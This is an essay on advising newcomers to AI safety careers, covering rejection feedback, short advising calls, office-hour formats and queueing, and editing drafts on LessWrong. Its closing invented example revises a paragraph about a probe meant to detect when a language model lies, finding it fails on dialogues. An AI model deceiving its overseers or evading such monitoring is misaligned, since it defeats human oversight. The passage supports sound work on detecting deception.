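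The form itself can be useful too. Hutchinson planned to send applicants their answers in a document they could easily share with friends and mentors. One person who felt "pretty heavy-hearted" after a rejection wanted 80,000 Hours to go further and match applicants willing to comment on each other's plans. This person was too shy to approach strangers, but said doing so would be much less scary if 80,000 Hours officially recommended it.

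Personal feedback can help even more. In *Benefits of being rejected from CEA's Online Team*, Ben describes people he turned down for jobs at the Centre for Effective Altruism. One received a skill-building grant after Ben endorsed them based on what he had learned in the hiring process. Another, Carly, wrote months later to thank him for helping her move her career into effective altruism. But you learn much more about a person from a hiring process than from a ten-minute form, and Ben had far fewer people to write to. Five minutes of feedback on each of 8,000 applications would take almost 700 hours.

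A large service can still give a specific reason if reviewers choose it from a short list while they read. The applicant may need to read the introductory material first, or already know everyone the advisers could introduce, or work in a field that none of the advisers understands. The reviewer then adds one suggestion that fits. An invented example:

> Thank you for applying. We can't offer you a call this time because none of our advisers knows formal verification well enough to help you choose between your two thesis topics. Effective Thesis supports students with this kind of decision, so we suggest writing to them this week (link). We've attached your answers in a document you can share with a friend or a lecturer. You're welcome to apply again in six months, or sooner if your plans change. We made this decision from a short form, and we sometimes get it wrong.

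## Running a short advising call

An adviser has little time. Calls at AI Safety Quest last 30 minutes, Arkose's averaged 37, and Hutchinson said in 2019 that those at 80,000 Hours lasted about an hour. Omer Nevo's *Guide for conducting career consultation*, which draws on a year of consultations in the effective altruism community in Israel, assumes 60 to 120 minutes. Nevo wants advisers to ask questions for at least 15 to 20 minutes before they offer any opinion, which would take at least half of a 30-minute call. In a short call, the adviser therefore has to start from what the caller has already written and aim at one decision.

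Here is one way to fit the steps into 40 minutes.

| Minutes | What the adviser does | What both should have by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Says what the call can cover and proposes a decision to work on | One sentence they agree on |
| 5–17 | Asks what the caller knows, has tried and can't change | The fact or worry that is holding up the decision |
| 17–30 | Compares two or three options | A provisional order, in the caller's words |
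| 30–37 | Fixes a next step and considers an introduction | An action with a date |
| 37–40 | Asks the caller to sum up | A summary the adviser has corrected |

### From the form to a next step

In its preparation document, 80,000 Hours asks callers what they are naturally most skilled at and what their key uncertainties are. In the interview that Vaidehi summarises, Hutchinson said it makes a huge difference when someone has thought these questions through. But some callers don't discover their question until they start talking, so the adviser's reading of the form is only a first guess.

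Suppose Priya, a civil servant, writes on her form that she wants to "get into AI governance" and, further down, mentions a master's degree with a deposit due on 30 October. The adviser opens by asking whether the deposit is the most useful thing to settle today. The start of the call is also the time to say what it won't cover. Advisers at 80,000 Hours, for example, don't usually review CVs or rehearse interviews, and they can't hire anyone. If the adviser still can't say what progress is possible, Nevo advises them to keep asking questions.

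Sudhanshu Kasewa has advised about 1,400 people for 80,000 Hours. In *Sudhanshu Kasewa's quick takes*, he lists questions he often asks: what the caller's default plan is, which roles they have applied for and why, whether they got interviews, how soon they need a job and what is blocking them. When the caller names an obstacle, he asks what they have already tried and what they learned from it. Nevo gives the example of someone who hated their master's because the problems were "too abstract". The adviser needs to ask what the person means by "abstract", because the complaint could rule out all of academia, one field or a single lab. When Priya says employers require the degree, the adviser asks which ones and learns that she has read three job adverts and applied for nothing.

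Questions about values can also change the answer. Hutchinson has spoken to people who said they cared a lot about climate change but not much about future generations, then realised during the conversation that they cared about climate change because of future people. In a 40-minute call, these questions are worth pursuing only if they could reorder the options. Advisers at 80,000 Hours usually ask people early in their careers about their current situation and default path, then set skills aside and discuss what the world needs. That discussion suits a student whose choice is still open, but it would take up most of Priya's call.

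Hutchinson aims to leave people with a ranked list whose top two or three options are clear, each with a next step and a way to test whether it suits them. She also tries to add options, which disappoints some callers who hoped to rule a few out. When the list is long, she has only a couple of minutes for each option. In a short call, a sensible compromise is to add at most one, which can be simple. For example, someone at a tech company told Hutchinson they planned to move in a couple of years, and she suggested applying to DeepMind straight away. They did, and got a job.

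Priya's adviser adds the option of deferring the degree for a year. The choice now depends mainly on whether employers would interview her without the degree, which she can find out before the deposit is due.

Nevo then asks how realistic the plan is and how long it will take. Nevo also asks, "What is a plausible scenario where you wouldn't follow through with the plan?" Priya expects a busy fortnight at work, so she agrees to send two short emails to hiring managers by 16 October instead of completing a job application. She puts the date in her calendar before the call ends.

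Kasewa recommends pausing the call to make a useful introduction, because he tends to forget otherwise. He would be more cautious about introductions to people whose time is far more valuable than the caller's. The adviser can check that the caller wants the introduction, then immediately send the other person a two-line message asking if they are willing. Arkose introduced people to its experts only when their research interests clearly matched.

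### The written follow-up

Nevo considers a written follow-up very important because it makes people much more likely to act on the conversation. His sample email went to a student with applications due in three to four weeks, and it separates what she should look at now from what can wait until afterwards. Priya's could look like this:

> Hi Priya, you're deciding by 30 October whether to pay the deposit. At the moment you'd rather apply for jobs first, unless employers say they won't interview you without the degree. You'll ask the two hiring managers we picked about that by Friday 16 October. I've asked Tom if he'd answer the question too, and I'll let you know what he says. I know of two teams that hired civil servants without a master's. I'm only guessing that your university allows deferral, so could you check with admissions? The only thing to read now is the attached job advert, because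 it lists the experience Tom's team wanted. I'll email you in mid-November to ask what you decided.

The email records the decision, the next step and how sure the adviser was. Nevo suggests checking in again after a month or two, since people rarely change careers right after one conversation, even a good one.

For callers who are further from a decision, Kasewa sends questions instead of a plan. He asks them to write down about five uncertainties that would change what they do if resolved, then two to four actions that would reduce those uncertainties, preferably ones that take little time or effort. One person told him that every time they sat down to reply, they ended up acting on the prompts and didn't need to write back.

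### Different callers, different calls

AI Safety Quest recruits volunteer "navigators" who, according to its advert, *Peer Advisor at AI Safety Quest*, typically aren't experts in AI safety but are confident about finding their way around the field. It trains them to help callers map out areas to focus on, choose concrete next steps and find people with similar interests or complementary skills. A volunteer who can't judge a research plan can still do this well, provided they say so when asked about one and pass the question on.

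Arkose's callers, by contrast, often knew far more about machine learning than about safety, and needed to hear how the research related to their own work. One engineer, Salman Mohammadi, said on Arkose's website that the advice suited mid- and late-career professionals, who may not fit the commonly suggested ways into the field. Hannes Whittingham, a machine learning scientist, was most pleased with a series of steps he could act on. Arkose chose which testimonials to publish, so they show what its best calls contained, not how often calls went that well.

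### The LinkedIn pilot of May 2026

Jen, a former Google employee who organises the effective altruism community in San Francisco, published *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler* on LinkedIn on 22 May 2026, after layoffs at Meta. She asked people who had lost tech jobs to add AI safety to their job search, and offered free advising calls through her public calendar. In *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* (2026), she reports that people booked 27 calls within 24 hours.

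She replaced the calendar with an intake form after the first day. BlueDot gave her a small grant to run the post as an advert for 12 days. By 2 June, LinkedIn had displayed it about 118,000 times, another 13 people had filled in the form, and about ten had sent messages.

Jen closed the pilot when she had held about 11 of the 27 calls. The other calls were no-shows, cancellations or still to come.

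Jen sorted callers by how far they had got. Stage 1 meant no background in AI safety, and stage 1.5 meant a related background such as ethics or trust and safety, the work of dealing with abuse and harmful content on online platforms. People at stage 2 had read or watched something about AI safety, those at stage 3 had applied to BlueDot, and those at stage 4 had applied for jobs listed by 80,000 Hours. She had expected stage 2 callers who were already convinced and needed guidance on what to do next, but many needed an introduction to the field. People from trust and safety, for instance, tended to think of AI safety as an extension of their old job, concerned with users abusing a system or a system producing prohibited content.

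She also found that her materials didn't work for them. While talking to a software engineer, she opened her own guide to the field and realised that it was too much for someone who didn't yet know what a career in it looked like. On a call with a senior product manager, the 80,000 Hours job board was also too much, even filtered by seniority. She eventually drew a simpler outline of possible career destinations to talk through.

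Five callers stood out. Jen planned to keep two in mind for future openings, including a parent with a philosophy background who was building AI evaluations. A third lived in New York, so she brought a local organiser, Jonathan Calenzani, onto the call, and he connected the caller to events there. She chose the other two for monthly check-ins and active coaching.

One of the two was a self-motivated senior professional in Berkeley who was at stage 2. In her follow-up email, Jen made three suggestions in order of priority. The first was to take a BlueDot course, because the person was already learning from too many sources at once. The second was to apply for mid-career advising, and the third was to browse the project database of SPAR, a research mentoring programme, to get a feel for the research. She added a calendar invitation for late June.

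The other person lived in London and was at stage 4. The email to them had eight numbered items, starting with coaching from EA UK, followed by grants, local events, two training programmes and several articles, and ending with another organisation's AI initiative. The sixth item was an offer to look at the person's answers on their BlueDot application and find out what had gone wrong. Jen also outlined a possible route in which an unpaid project would support a grant application and then job applications.

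In July she added results from the first month. The Frontier Security Residency in Las Vegas accepted a mid-career programme lead, and an operations candidate reached the late interview stages for a job. An experienced professional took part in a hackathon and met EA UK. Another went to Manifest, a forecasting conference, to meet people in the field, and someone applied to Surplus.dev. Jen made five introductions and two connections with recruiters, and about two people joined a community of AI safety founders. She counted at least five applications to BlueDot but did not know how many went to other programmes and advising services.

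All of these outcomes are self-reported, and the pilot had no comparison group. People who book a call within a day of reading a post are already looking for something, and some would have applied to the same programmes without talking to Jen. Some results may also have come more from the post than from the calls. BlueDot confirmed five course applications that credited the post, but those applicants may never have spoken to her. The account is much better evidence of what happens when an adviser lets strangers book calls than of what the calls achieve.

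### How calls go wrong

Jen had several no-shows, and one person whose call she had prepared for turned up without remembering why they had booked. She found this demoralising. We can't work out a no-show rate because she grouped missed calls with cancelled and future ones. She concluded that she should have used a form sooner. Putting the form before the calendar makes people write down why they want to talk, and a reminder that quotes their answer gives them a reason to turn up or cancel. The form will also put off some people who would have come. That may partly explain the fall from 27 bookings in a day to 13 forms over the rest of the campaign, though posts also get most of their attention early.

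A call can also turn into a tour of the field. In a comment on *New homepage for AI safety resources*, a navigator from AI Safety Quest said they could run about a third of their calls as a guided walk through AISafety.com. That may be what a caller at stage 1 needs. Brad Knox, a computer science professor, valued the "initial map" of the field he got from Arkose. But if someone with a deposit due in three weeks gets the same tour, the adviser will do most of the talking, and the caller will leave knowing the names of 15 organisations but no closer to a decision. Sending the map beforehand leaves time for the caller's question.

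Advisers often send long reading lists after such a call. Jen had seen that her guide overwhelmed people, and her email to Berkeley was short, but her email to London still had eight items. An item that could go to any caller probably doesn't belong in the email. The most personal item in the London email, an offer to read the failed application, was sixth on the list and would have been better first.

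An adviser who hasn't compared a caller's experience with a particular role has no basis for telling them they're qualified. In her LinkedIn post, Jen told people who had spent five to ten years "executing in Tech" that they were qualified for much of what the field needed. She also put the field's funding at $50 million, and a commenter replied that one funder, Coefficient Giving, had made $140 million in technical safety grants in 2025 alone. Another commenter, whose organisation had just been hiring, described a flood of qualified candidates and said it had turned down people with both exceptional talent and exceptional passion. One hiring round isn't enough to show how hard it is to get a job across the field, and a reader of Jen's later post thought safety roles were more abundant than ever. Jen did warn that the change would be difficult and advised people to carry on with their normal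 job search, which limits the damage if she was too optimistic.

In a 2023 question thread led by Abigail Hoskin, advisers at 80,000 Hours said openly that some people who try to enter technical safety won't get a job in it. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that applicants not conclude much about their CV until it has had ten rejections without an interview, and then build skills in industry. They admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary. Unlike reassurance, a rule like this can help a caller decide when to change plans.

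Advisers can also favour their own organisation or cause. Someone in the same thread had heard that 80,000 Hours calls "just tell everyone to go into AI safety", and asked for figures to refute it. The advisers had none, but replied that they deferred to people's preferences and that some advisers had considered AI safety and decided against it for themselves. They also said that 97% of Hoskin's callers had rated their call at least somewhat useful. That doesn't refute the claim, since people who were talked into AI safety could still rate the call as useful. Kasewa says openly that his work is mainly about getting people more familiar with AI safety, excited about it and active in it. The organisation's current application page is about AI from the first line, so new applicants can see the focus before they apply.

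Much of this bias probably comes from what advisers know. Hutchinson, who had worked at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, found it easier to help people move into global priorities research, largely because she knew specific jobs and people in the field. Jen's first suggestions were a course from BlueDot, which had paid for her advert, and coaching from an effective altruism group. Both may have been good advice. Advisers can check for this bias by comparing the first recommendations in their last 20 follow-up emails. If they nearly always recommended the same thing to different kinds of callers, they are relying too much on their own connections.

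### Deferring to the adviser

An adviser's opinion is more useful on who is hiring than on whether to leave a job because, as Nevo points out, the caller knows far more about their own situation than the adviser does, even after an hour's conversation. He adds that 80,000 Hours has drastically changed its recommendations over the years. He thinks people should do what they themselves believe is best, partly because they are then more likely to stay motivated.

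80,000 Hours used to invite more deference than it does now. In its early years, staff researched a person's case, talked to them for several hours, did more research and came back with an answer. Hutchinson later offered people many considerations and helped them think these through. She knew some callers found this annoying because they wanted an answer.

An adviser who has seen 50 people attempt the same career change and will only ask questions is withholding the most useful thing they know. It is better to ask for the caller's ranking first, then give an opinion and the reasons for it. Nevo wants advisers to separate facts from opinions, say how sure they are, describe the downsides of anything they recommend and be completely willing to say "I don't know". He also warns them about wanting to seem clever, generalising from their own careers, and pushing for a bigger or faster change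 so that the call will have made a difference. It helps if callers know what the adviser's opinion is based on. One person who was offered a choice of advisers at 80,000 Hours noticed that they all seemed to have little professional experience, and suggested hiring some with more.

Nevo recommends that an adviser who disagrees with a caller acknowledge the caller's view, say that the question is complicated and describe a case that points the other way, without expecting the caller to agree. He finds that people get less defensive and are more likely to take in some of the doubt. The method is gentle but also effective at persuading people, so an adviser who hopes to move them towards a particular cause should say so before using it.

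The adviser can use the last three minutes of the call to catch a caller who is just deferring to them, before she acts on the advice. If Priya explains that she is applying for jobs first because two teams have hired people like her and she can defer the degree, she can change her mind if one of those facts turns out to be wrong. If she says it's because the adviser thought it was best, they should go back to comparing the job and the degree, even if the call runs over.

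## Holding office hours

An adviser on a call can adapt to one person whose form they have read, but someone holding office hours makes most decisions before anyone arrives. The host chooses whether people book or drop in, whether visitors talk in private or in a group, who may come, and what visitors may ask about.

### Formats in use

Mox's *AI Safety & Biosecurity Career Pivot Office Hours* are open to anyone who registers, but the hosts discuss only career changes, including moves into advocacy or founding an organisation. Hosts who stick to one subject can prepare the same few resources for everyone and still help people they don't know.

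A researcher who writes about machine learning made nearly the opposite choices in *AI Office Hours* (2025). The researcher began offering four private 15-minute video calls a month in August 2025 and raised the number to six in January 2026 because of the enthusiastic response. People sign up through a short intake form, first come, first served, and slots open a month ahead to avoid spam and repeated sign-ups. Visitors can ask about anything from training large models to study plans and early research ideas, but the researcher won't debug code, read full papers, refer people for jobs or supervise a project. The calls cover AI in general, but an alignment researcher could exclude almost the same requests, since nearly all of them would take more than 15 minutes or are things a host can't responsibly do for a stranger.

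A group can also limit who attends. *Alignment Researcher Coffee Time* invited researchers to talk about their work online for an hour every Monday. By default, the hour was for members of the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and their guests, mostly to avoid explaining "AI Risk 101" every week. But it was also open to anyone who was genuinely interested, had read some of the forum's posts and was starting to form a picture of the field. A newcomer can do that much reading in a few weekends, so this is a fairer requirement than membership.

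Public hours with senior alignment researchers seem to be rare. MLC's *Machine Learning Office Hours* lists eight researchers who volunteer for one-to-one meetings, but their preferred topics are mostly general machine learning and graduate school. The company Softmax hosts informal monthly gatherings in San Francisco for researchers and engineers who think seriously about alignment. AI Plans, a training programme, has bookable advisers.

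Events are a better place to look for office hours. Edge City gave mentors at one event sign-up sheets that each divided an hour into four 15-minute slots, and one sheet was for AI and AI safety. At an AI safety coworking day, Mox scheduled three office hours two hours apart, with Austin Chen of the funder Manifund, Karl Koch of The AI Whistleblower Initiative and Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours. The event page listed 35 people as going. A host at such an event can keep working if nobody comes, and visitors have somewhere to wait.

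During a funder's office hours, a newcomer can ask whether a project is worth an application before spending days on one. Funders can also answer such questions in writing. In a 2023 thread that includes the question *How is the search going for the new LTFF chair?*, most grantmakers at the Long-Term Future Fund agreed to set aside time for questions on the EA Forum, and one named two days when he would post answers. The fund now appears on Manifund's list of funders as the Transformative AI Fund.

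### How many people fit in an hour

An hour has room for four private 15-minute conversations if none overruns. If four people come to a drop-in hour on average, and each decides independently whether to come, the number of visitors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The chance of exactly *n* visitors is e⁻⁴ × 4ⁿ / n!, so more than four people come about 37% of the time, and two or fewer about 24%.

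The host therefore sees an average of only 3.2 people a week, even if everyone arrives at the start. On average, another 0.8 people a week come when the hour is already full, and 0.8 slots a week go unused because some weeks are quieter.

Booking doesn't change this average if people who don't get a slot give up. But it lets the fifth person see online that the hour is full before travelling across the city, and the host can read the intake forms beforehand.

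A waiting list moves people from busy sessions to quiet ones. If the list starts empty, the host sees about 3.6 people per session over the first 12 sessions, but about 4.4 people are still waiting at the end. The list tends to keep growing because extra requests carry over to the next session but unused slots don't. Adding a fifth slot per session stops this growth and keeps the list at about one person on average.

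In a shared hour, the host can let everyone in, and the time available for each question depends on how many different questions people bring. Seven or more people come about 11% of the time. If seven people each bring a different question, they get about eight and a half minutes each. But if four of them want to know whether to apply for a doctorate, the host can answer them together in 15 minutes, leaving 45 for the other three.

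| Arrangement, with average demand of four | Seen per session | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-in, four private slots | 3.2 | 0.8 leave without a conversation |
| Booking, four slots | 3.2 | 0.8 find out beforehand that it's full |
| Booking and a waiting list, four slots, first 12 sessions | 3.6 | 4.4 are waiting at the end |
| Booking and a waiting list, five slots | 4.0 | About one is waiting at any time |
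| Shared hour | 4.0 | Nobody misses out, but some get little time |

These figures apply only if everyone with a booking turns up. With no-shows, a booked hour does worse than the table shows unless the host can call someone from the waiting list at short notice.

University teachers handle crowded office hours in several ways. According to *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020), a sign-up queue works for up to about ten students. Beyond that, staff are under pressure to get through everyone, and Berkeley's queue software lets one instructor help all the students with the same question together. An instructor interviewed for *Exploring Variations in STEM Instructors’ Approaches to Office Hours* asks students she has already helped to compare notes with the next arrival. In an online course described in *Database (Lecture) Streams on the Cloud*, students joined a shared waiting area,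 and a tutor then moved them to a private channel. An alignment host could combine these methods by answering general questions in a shared room for 45 minutes, then keeping the last 15 minutes for someone with a private question.

The Poisson model fails when visitors share a deadline, because many come at once. *Implementation of Split Deadlines in a Large CS1 Course* (Chen, Li et al., 2024) reports an average of 875 requests for help on each project deadline day in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois in autumn 2021. A year later, the course randomly divided its students into two groups with deadlines a day apart. Requests fell to 705 on the earlier day and 553 on the later one, and students got 10 or 11 minutes of help on average instead of about five. The average wait fell only slightly, from 57.5 minutes to 55.7 and 50.7, but in the smaller spring course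 it fell from 39 minutes to about 24. The projects also changed between years, so the split deadlines may not explain all of the improvement.

An incentive to start early can also spread demand. *Using Assignment Incentives to Reduce Student Procrastination and Encourage Code Review Interactions* (2023) describes a course that gave a 10% bonus for finishing an assignment by the Monday before its Friday deadline. Attendance at help sessions peaked on Monday, and few students came on Friday. A fellowship that holds office hours for applicants could similarly offer to comment on a paragraph of the application, but only at the session a week before the deadline.

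### Who comes and who stays away

In a survey of more than 600 students, summarised in The Teaching Professor's *Why Students Don’t Attend Office Hours*, 66% had not attended any office hours for the course in question, and only 8% went more than once a month. Attendance was also low in a small global surgery course, where learners used only seven of the 18 hours on offer, according to *With equity in mind*.

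Students skip office hours partly for practical reasons. *Student motivations and barriers toward online and in-person office hours* (Hsu, Rowland-Goldsmith and Schwartz, 2022) surveyed life sciences students and their instructors at a Californian university (531 students and 15 instructors, according to McMaster University's *Spotlight on SOTL*). About 41% of students mentioned having no questions, about as many mentioned a schedule conflict, and 11% felt intimidated.

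For *Post-Pandemic Motivations and Barriers for Office Hours Attendance in Biomedical Engineering* (2025), Manion, Denzler and colleagues asked students in two courses at Northwestern University what had kept them away from office hours. Of the 102 who answered, 28 complained that there were too many people or didn't want to be the only one there. Another 25 had found office hours unhelpful, 18 were intimidated and 16 weren't sure how to use them. A shared hour with a few people avoids both overcrowding and an awkward meeting alone with a stranger. But it won't suit everyone, since eight students were put off by other people's questions.

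There is no clear pattern in who attends. Hsu and colleagues found only minimal differences in attendance between demographic groups, and Manion and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in the reasons students gave. Earlier research cited by Chen and colleagues found that women came more often, as did students who were weaker at applying their knowledge to new problems.

Some of the evidence on what raises attendance is encouraging but weak. Wetzel, a biology teacher, used to see one or two students a week from his biostatistics classes at office hours. After he tried four methods from a project on improving office hours, a third to a half of the class came, according to University Times' *Biology faculty member rethinks office hours with student needs first*. But this was one teacher comparing his own classes, and he made all four changes together, so it's unclear which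 ones worked.

Manion and colleagues also tried to make office hours more welcoming in one of their courses. Students mentioned intimidation in 30% of answers before the course and in none afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A change in the survey question could also explain the drop more simply. The first survey asked what had discouraged students from coming, while the second, as the paper describes it, asked only why they had chosen to come.

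Appointments help some people and deter others. Inside Higher Ed reports a survey in which one in five students couldn't attend office hours because of schedule clashes, and suggests letting students book. But *Everyone is new to this* (2021) reports that when some instructors asked students to arrange a visit, the request seemed to put them off. It made the meeting feel more formal, and students could no longer listen with their cameras off until they were ready to speak. The safest choice is a fixed drop-in hour, plus one or two bookable slots at a different time of day.

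Online office hours are easier to attend, and students in the Californian survey found them less intimidating, but Baylor University's *Making the Most of Office Hours* says an online option may not increase attendance dramatically. The case for meeting online is much stronger for a host whose potential visitors live in a dozen countries than for one on a campus.

The host also has to be there, because a newcomer who finds an empty video call may not try again. The interview study of instructors cites earlier research by Pfund and colleagues, which found that nearly a quarter of instructors were absent or unavailable during their scheduled hours.

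These findings only partly apply to alignment. Students have assignments and grades, and of the 106 who told Manion and colleagues why they had attended office hours, 57 mentioned help with an assignment. Newcomers have no set work to bring, so even more of them may not know what to ask. But people who find a public office hour have usually gone looking for one. The attendance rates are therefore a poor guide to how many newcomers will come, though the complaints about crowding, timing and not having a question probably apply. University researchers can also survey a whole class, including people who never attend, while a host of public hours has no list of the people who stayed away.

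One easy response is to put five real questions from past visitors in the announcement, so that people can see what the hour is for. *Factors Influencing Student Motivations and Experiences in STEM Course Office Hours* (Dauber and Hsu, 2025) found that an instructor's description of office hours influences how valuable students expect them to be. Renaming office hours, as some universities have done, may matter less. In comments on Times Higher Education's *Death of office hours ‘damaging student-tutor relationships’* (2025), one reader said that renaming them "student hours" had increased attendance, and another said that their own university's rename had made no difference.

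### Turning repeated questions into a public page

A host who writes down each question after a session will soon see which ones recur. Berkeley's queue software automatically records what students ask about and when, and staff used those records to move helpers to the busiest hours. An alignment host only needs a spreadsheet with the date, the question and whether the answer depended on the person asking.

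Suppose one question takes ten minutes of every session, and writing a good answer takes two hours. The host gets the time back after 12 sessions, which is three months of weekly sessions or a year of monthly ones. The answer also helps readers who never attend, so it can be worth writing sooner. Once it is written, the host can send the link when someone books and use the session for any questions that remain.

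Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and a team of volunteers have collected material for Stampy, a public question-and-answer site, by running monthly threads for basic questions. People could ask questions they worried would seem stupid, and they didn't have to search for an answer first. People who replied could link to an existing answer and improve it. For a new question, they could write a little more than the asker needed, so that the reply would be useful to others.

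Some answers don't belong on a permanent page. A list of who is hiring may be wrong within weeks, so it needs a date and somebody to update it. When experts disagree, for example about which organisations do useful work, the page should name people on each side instead of presenting the host's view as settled. A visitor who is deciding whether to leave a job mostly needs someone to ask them about their circumstances.

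Once the page covers the common questions, a host should also expect fewer and harder ones. Chen and colleagues cite research in which students tended to try classmates, the course forum and other online resources first, and went to office hours when those failed. Harder questions may need two 30-minute slots instead of four short ones.

The host should replace the hour with the page if most visitors ask only what the page already answers and have no follow-up questions. An empty room isn't enough evidence, since people may have disliked the time or not heard about the hour. To check, the host can spend two months sending the page to everyone who books and asking whether they still want to talk. If nearly all cancel, the host can end the regular hour. It's still worth keeping a couple of bookable slots each month, linked at the bottom of the page, for readers whose questions it doesn't answer.

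## Giving feedback on a draft

Draft feedback, unlike office hours, doesn't require both people to be free at the same time. An author can send a post at midnight, and an editor can read it twice the next morning before commenting.

### From the button to the comments

On LessWrong, an author with enough karma can click a feedback button at the bottom of the post editor to open a chat in Intercom, the site's messaging tool. There, Justis asks what kind of feedback the author wants, such as fixing typos, pointing out unclear passages, looking for obvious mistakes in the reasoning or judging whether the post suits the site. If the author uses the site's standard editor, Justis puts comments and suggested changes next to the relevant sentences. He also writes a longer assessment in the chat, unless the author doesn't want one. The author can ignore any of the feedback.

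The service also covers posts that appear elsewhere, as long as the author intends to put them on LessWrong too. A newcomer can also ask about a formal academic paper that can't go on the site, and will get a case-by-case decision. Justis suggests asking in the evening, US Eastern time, for the fastest reply. Authors who have hidden Intercom in their settings need to turn it back on before asking. In 2021, one author clicked the button with the chat hidden and waited a few days for a reply, but the request had never gone through.

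LessWrong's staff had planned something broader when they launched the service that year. The table compares their plan with Justis's descriptions of the two services in May 2025.

| | LessWrong, 2021 plan | LessWrong, 2025 | EA Forum, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Staff or volunteers for quick checks, a copy editor for thorough ones | Justis | Justis |
| Specialist comment | Staff find someone in the subject | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
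| Where comments appear | Usually a Google Doc | The draft and the chat | The draft or a Google Doc |
| Expected wait | A day or two from staff, possibly longer from specialists | About a day | About a day |

By spring 2022, one editor, Justis, was already handling nearly all the requests, and he edited 32 posts in one month. A single editor can answer quickly and get to know an author's habits, but authors can no longer assume that somebody will look for a specialist for them.

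In the EA Forum version, the author also has to share the draft with Justis or send him a link to a Google Doc after clicking the button. Authors who only want to know whether the Forum's readers would like a post can ask the Forum team instead.

### Four questions, in order

An editor can save work by asking, in this order, whether a post is worth writing, whether its claim is true, whether a reader can follow the argument, and whether the prose is clean. If somebody published the same result last year, there may be no reason to check the statistics. If the statistics are wrong, the author will probably have to delete the paragraph explaining them, which is harder after someone has spent half an hour polishing it.

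Some university writing tutors work in a similar order. *We make the invisible visible*, an evaluation of one-to-one writing consultations at a UK university, describes a handbook that tells tutors to focus on argument, structure and the use of sources, and not to spend too long on minor grammar. The tutors have about 45 minutes with each student, plus time to read the text beforehand.

The order can't be strict, because nobody can check a claim without knowing what it means. Justis Mills (2026), in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, observes that when people write about something they don't understand well, the text stays a mess until they sort out the idea. An editor who can't work out what a sentence means should ask "Do you mean A or B?" instead of picking a meaning and rewriting the sentence, because the author may not have decided.

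If an author asks only for typo corrections, the editor should provide them. But if the editor notices that the main conclusion doesn't follow, they should mention it briefly at the start and let the author decide what to do about it.

Authors can also say which questions are still open. For the EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty (2026)*, an event for posting unfinished work, they can paste a notice at the top of the post. They can use one version to ask for comments that develop the idea and explain that criticism of the argument won't be as useful yet. If their content is almost ready, they can use another to invite the usual constructive feedback.

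### Justis's advice to LessWrong writers

Many authors ask Justis to proofread their drafts or make the language clearer, so he sees the same problems repeatedly. In *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users* (2022), he gives four pieces of advice, starting with the one he is most confident about.

Justis's first piece of advice is to beware of the word "this". In one of his examples, prominent people have shortened their forecasts because major advances keep coming, and "this is especially worrying". The reader has to work out whether the worry is about the forecasts or the advances. Justis thinks ambiguous uses of "this" do more than any other habit to make drafts feel hand-wavy. He recommends searching for the word and, wherever its meaning is in doubt, replacing it with the thing it refers to.

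Justis also asks authors to hedge each claim only as much as it needs. LessWrong users care about accuracy, and some combine hedges such as "it may be that" and "believe it could" in one sentence. Read literally, such a sentence speculates about what the writer believes, which the writer already knows. He keeps the hedge that expresses real uncertainty and cuts the others.

Next, he breaks up long sentences. Readers can then disagree with one point at a time, instead of having a vague feeling that something is wrong. He encourages authors to do this themselves, because an outside editor may not have the time or the nerve to replace whole sentences.

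Finally, he wants more links, images, examples and commas. He suggests writing for people who know much less than the intended audience. Looking for a link can also reveal that the author has misused a term. For example, people writing about AI sometimes say that it's time to pull "the fire alarm", but the post that introduced the phrase mainly argues that there isn't one. An author who then struggles to make the point in other words may find that they had no clear meaning in mind.

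Authors who would rather have an LLM clean up their prose should check the forum's rules first. Under the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), text that an LLM has substantially edited must go in a labelled block, while light edits are fine. In July, the EA Forum (2026) announced a trial of automatic labels based on each post's score from an AI-text detector.

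### One paragraph through all four levels

In this invented example, Lena has trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model is lying. Her draft begins:

> There's a lot of interest in using probes to detect lies and it might be possible that this could potentially solve deception, since we trained one on true and false statements and it got 96% accuracy, which shows that models can't hide lies from us, and this means labs should be using it.

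The editor first asks what readers will learn that they couldn't get from earlier posts about probes. Lena admits that other people have reported similar accuracy. She adds that she also tried her probe on dialogues, where it scored 58%, but left the result out because it looked like a failure. The editor thinks the failure is the best reason to publish, since a developer might otherwise trust a similar probe in a chatbot. Lena changes the subject of the post:

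> We trained a probe on true and false statements and it got 96% accuracy, but on dialogues this fell to 58%, which shows that probes can't detect lies, and this means it might be possible that labs potentially shouldn't use them.

Now the editor checks the claim. How many statements and dialogues were there, and had the probe seen any of them in training? Lena answers that it got 96 of 100 new statements right, and 58 of 100 dialogues, half of which contained a lie. Someone tossing a coin for each dialogue would get 58 or more right about 7% of the time, so the score is weak evidence that the probe works on dialogue at all. One probe on one model also can't show that every probe would fail. The paragraph becomes more accurate, though no easier to read:

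> We trained a probe on one model using true and false statements and it got 96 of 100 new statements right, but on 100 dialogues, half of which contained a lie, this fell to 58, which isn't clearly better than guessing, so it might be possible that this potentially doesn't work on dialogue and labs should test this first.

At the third level, the editor points out that readers won't know why the second test matters. Lena puts her question first, explains why she used dialogues and separates the steps:

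> A probe for detecting chatbot lies wouldn't help much if it worked only on isolated statements, because chatbots lie in conversation. We trained a probe on one model using true and false statements, and it classified 96 of 100 new statements correctly. On 100 dialogues, half of which contained a lie, it got 58 right, which isn't clearly better than guessing. The probe may not work on dialogue, and labs should test this first.

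Only the prose is left. The last two sentences use "this" three times and hedge one claim three times. Lena rewrites them, adds a definition of "probe" and links to her dialogues:

> On 100 dialogues, half of which contained a lie, the same probe got only 58 right, which isn't clearly better than guessing. It may not work on dialogue at all, so developers should test any probe on conversations before relying on it.

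If the editor had started with the prose, Lena would have got back a clean, readable paragraph claiming that probes might solve deception.

### What a general editor misses

An alignment researcher might still object to Lena's final version. Lena trained the probe on statements the model was reading, so it may have learned to recognise false statements, which is different from recognising when the model itself is lying. She could test this with dialogues in which the user says something false. If the probe does well on those, the conversational format probably isn't the problem.

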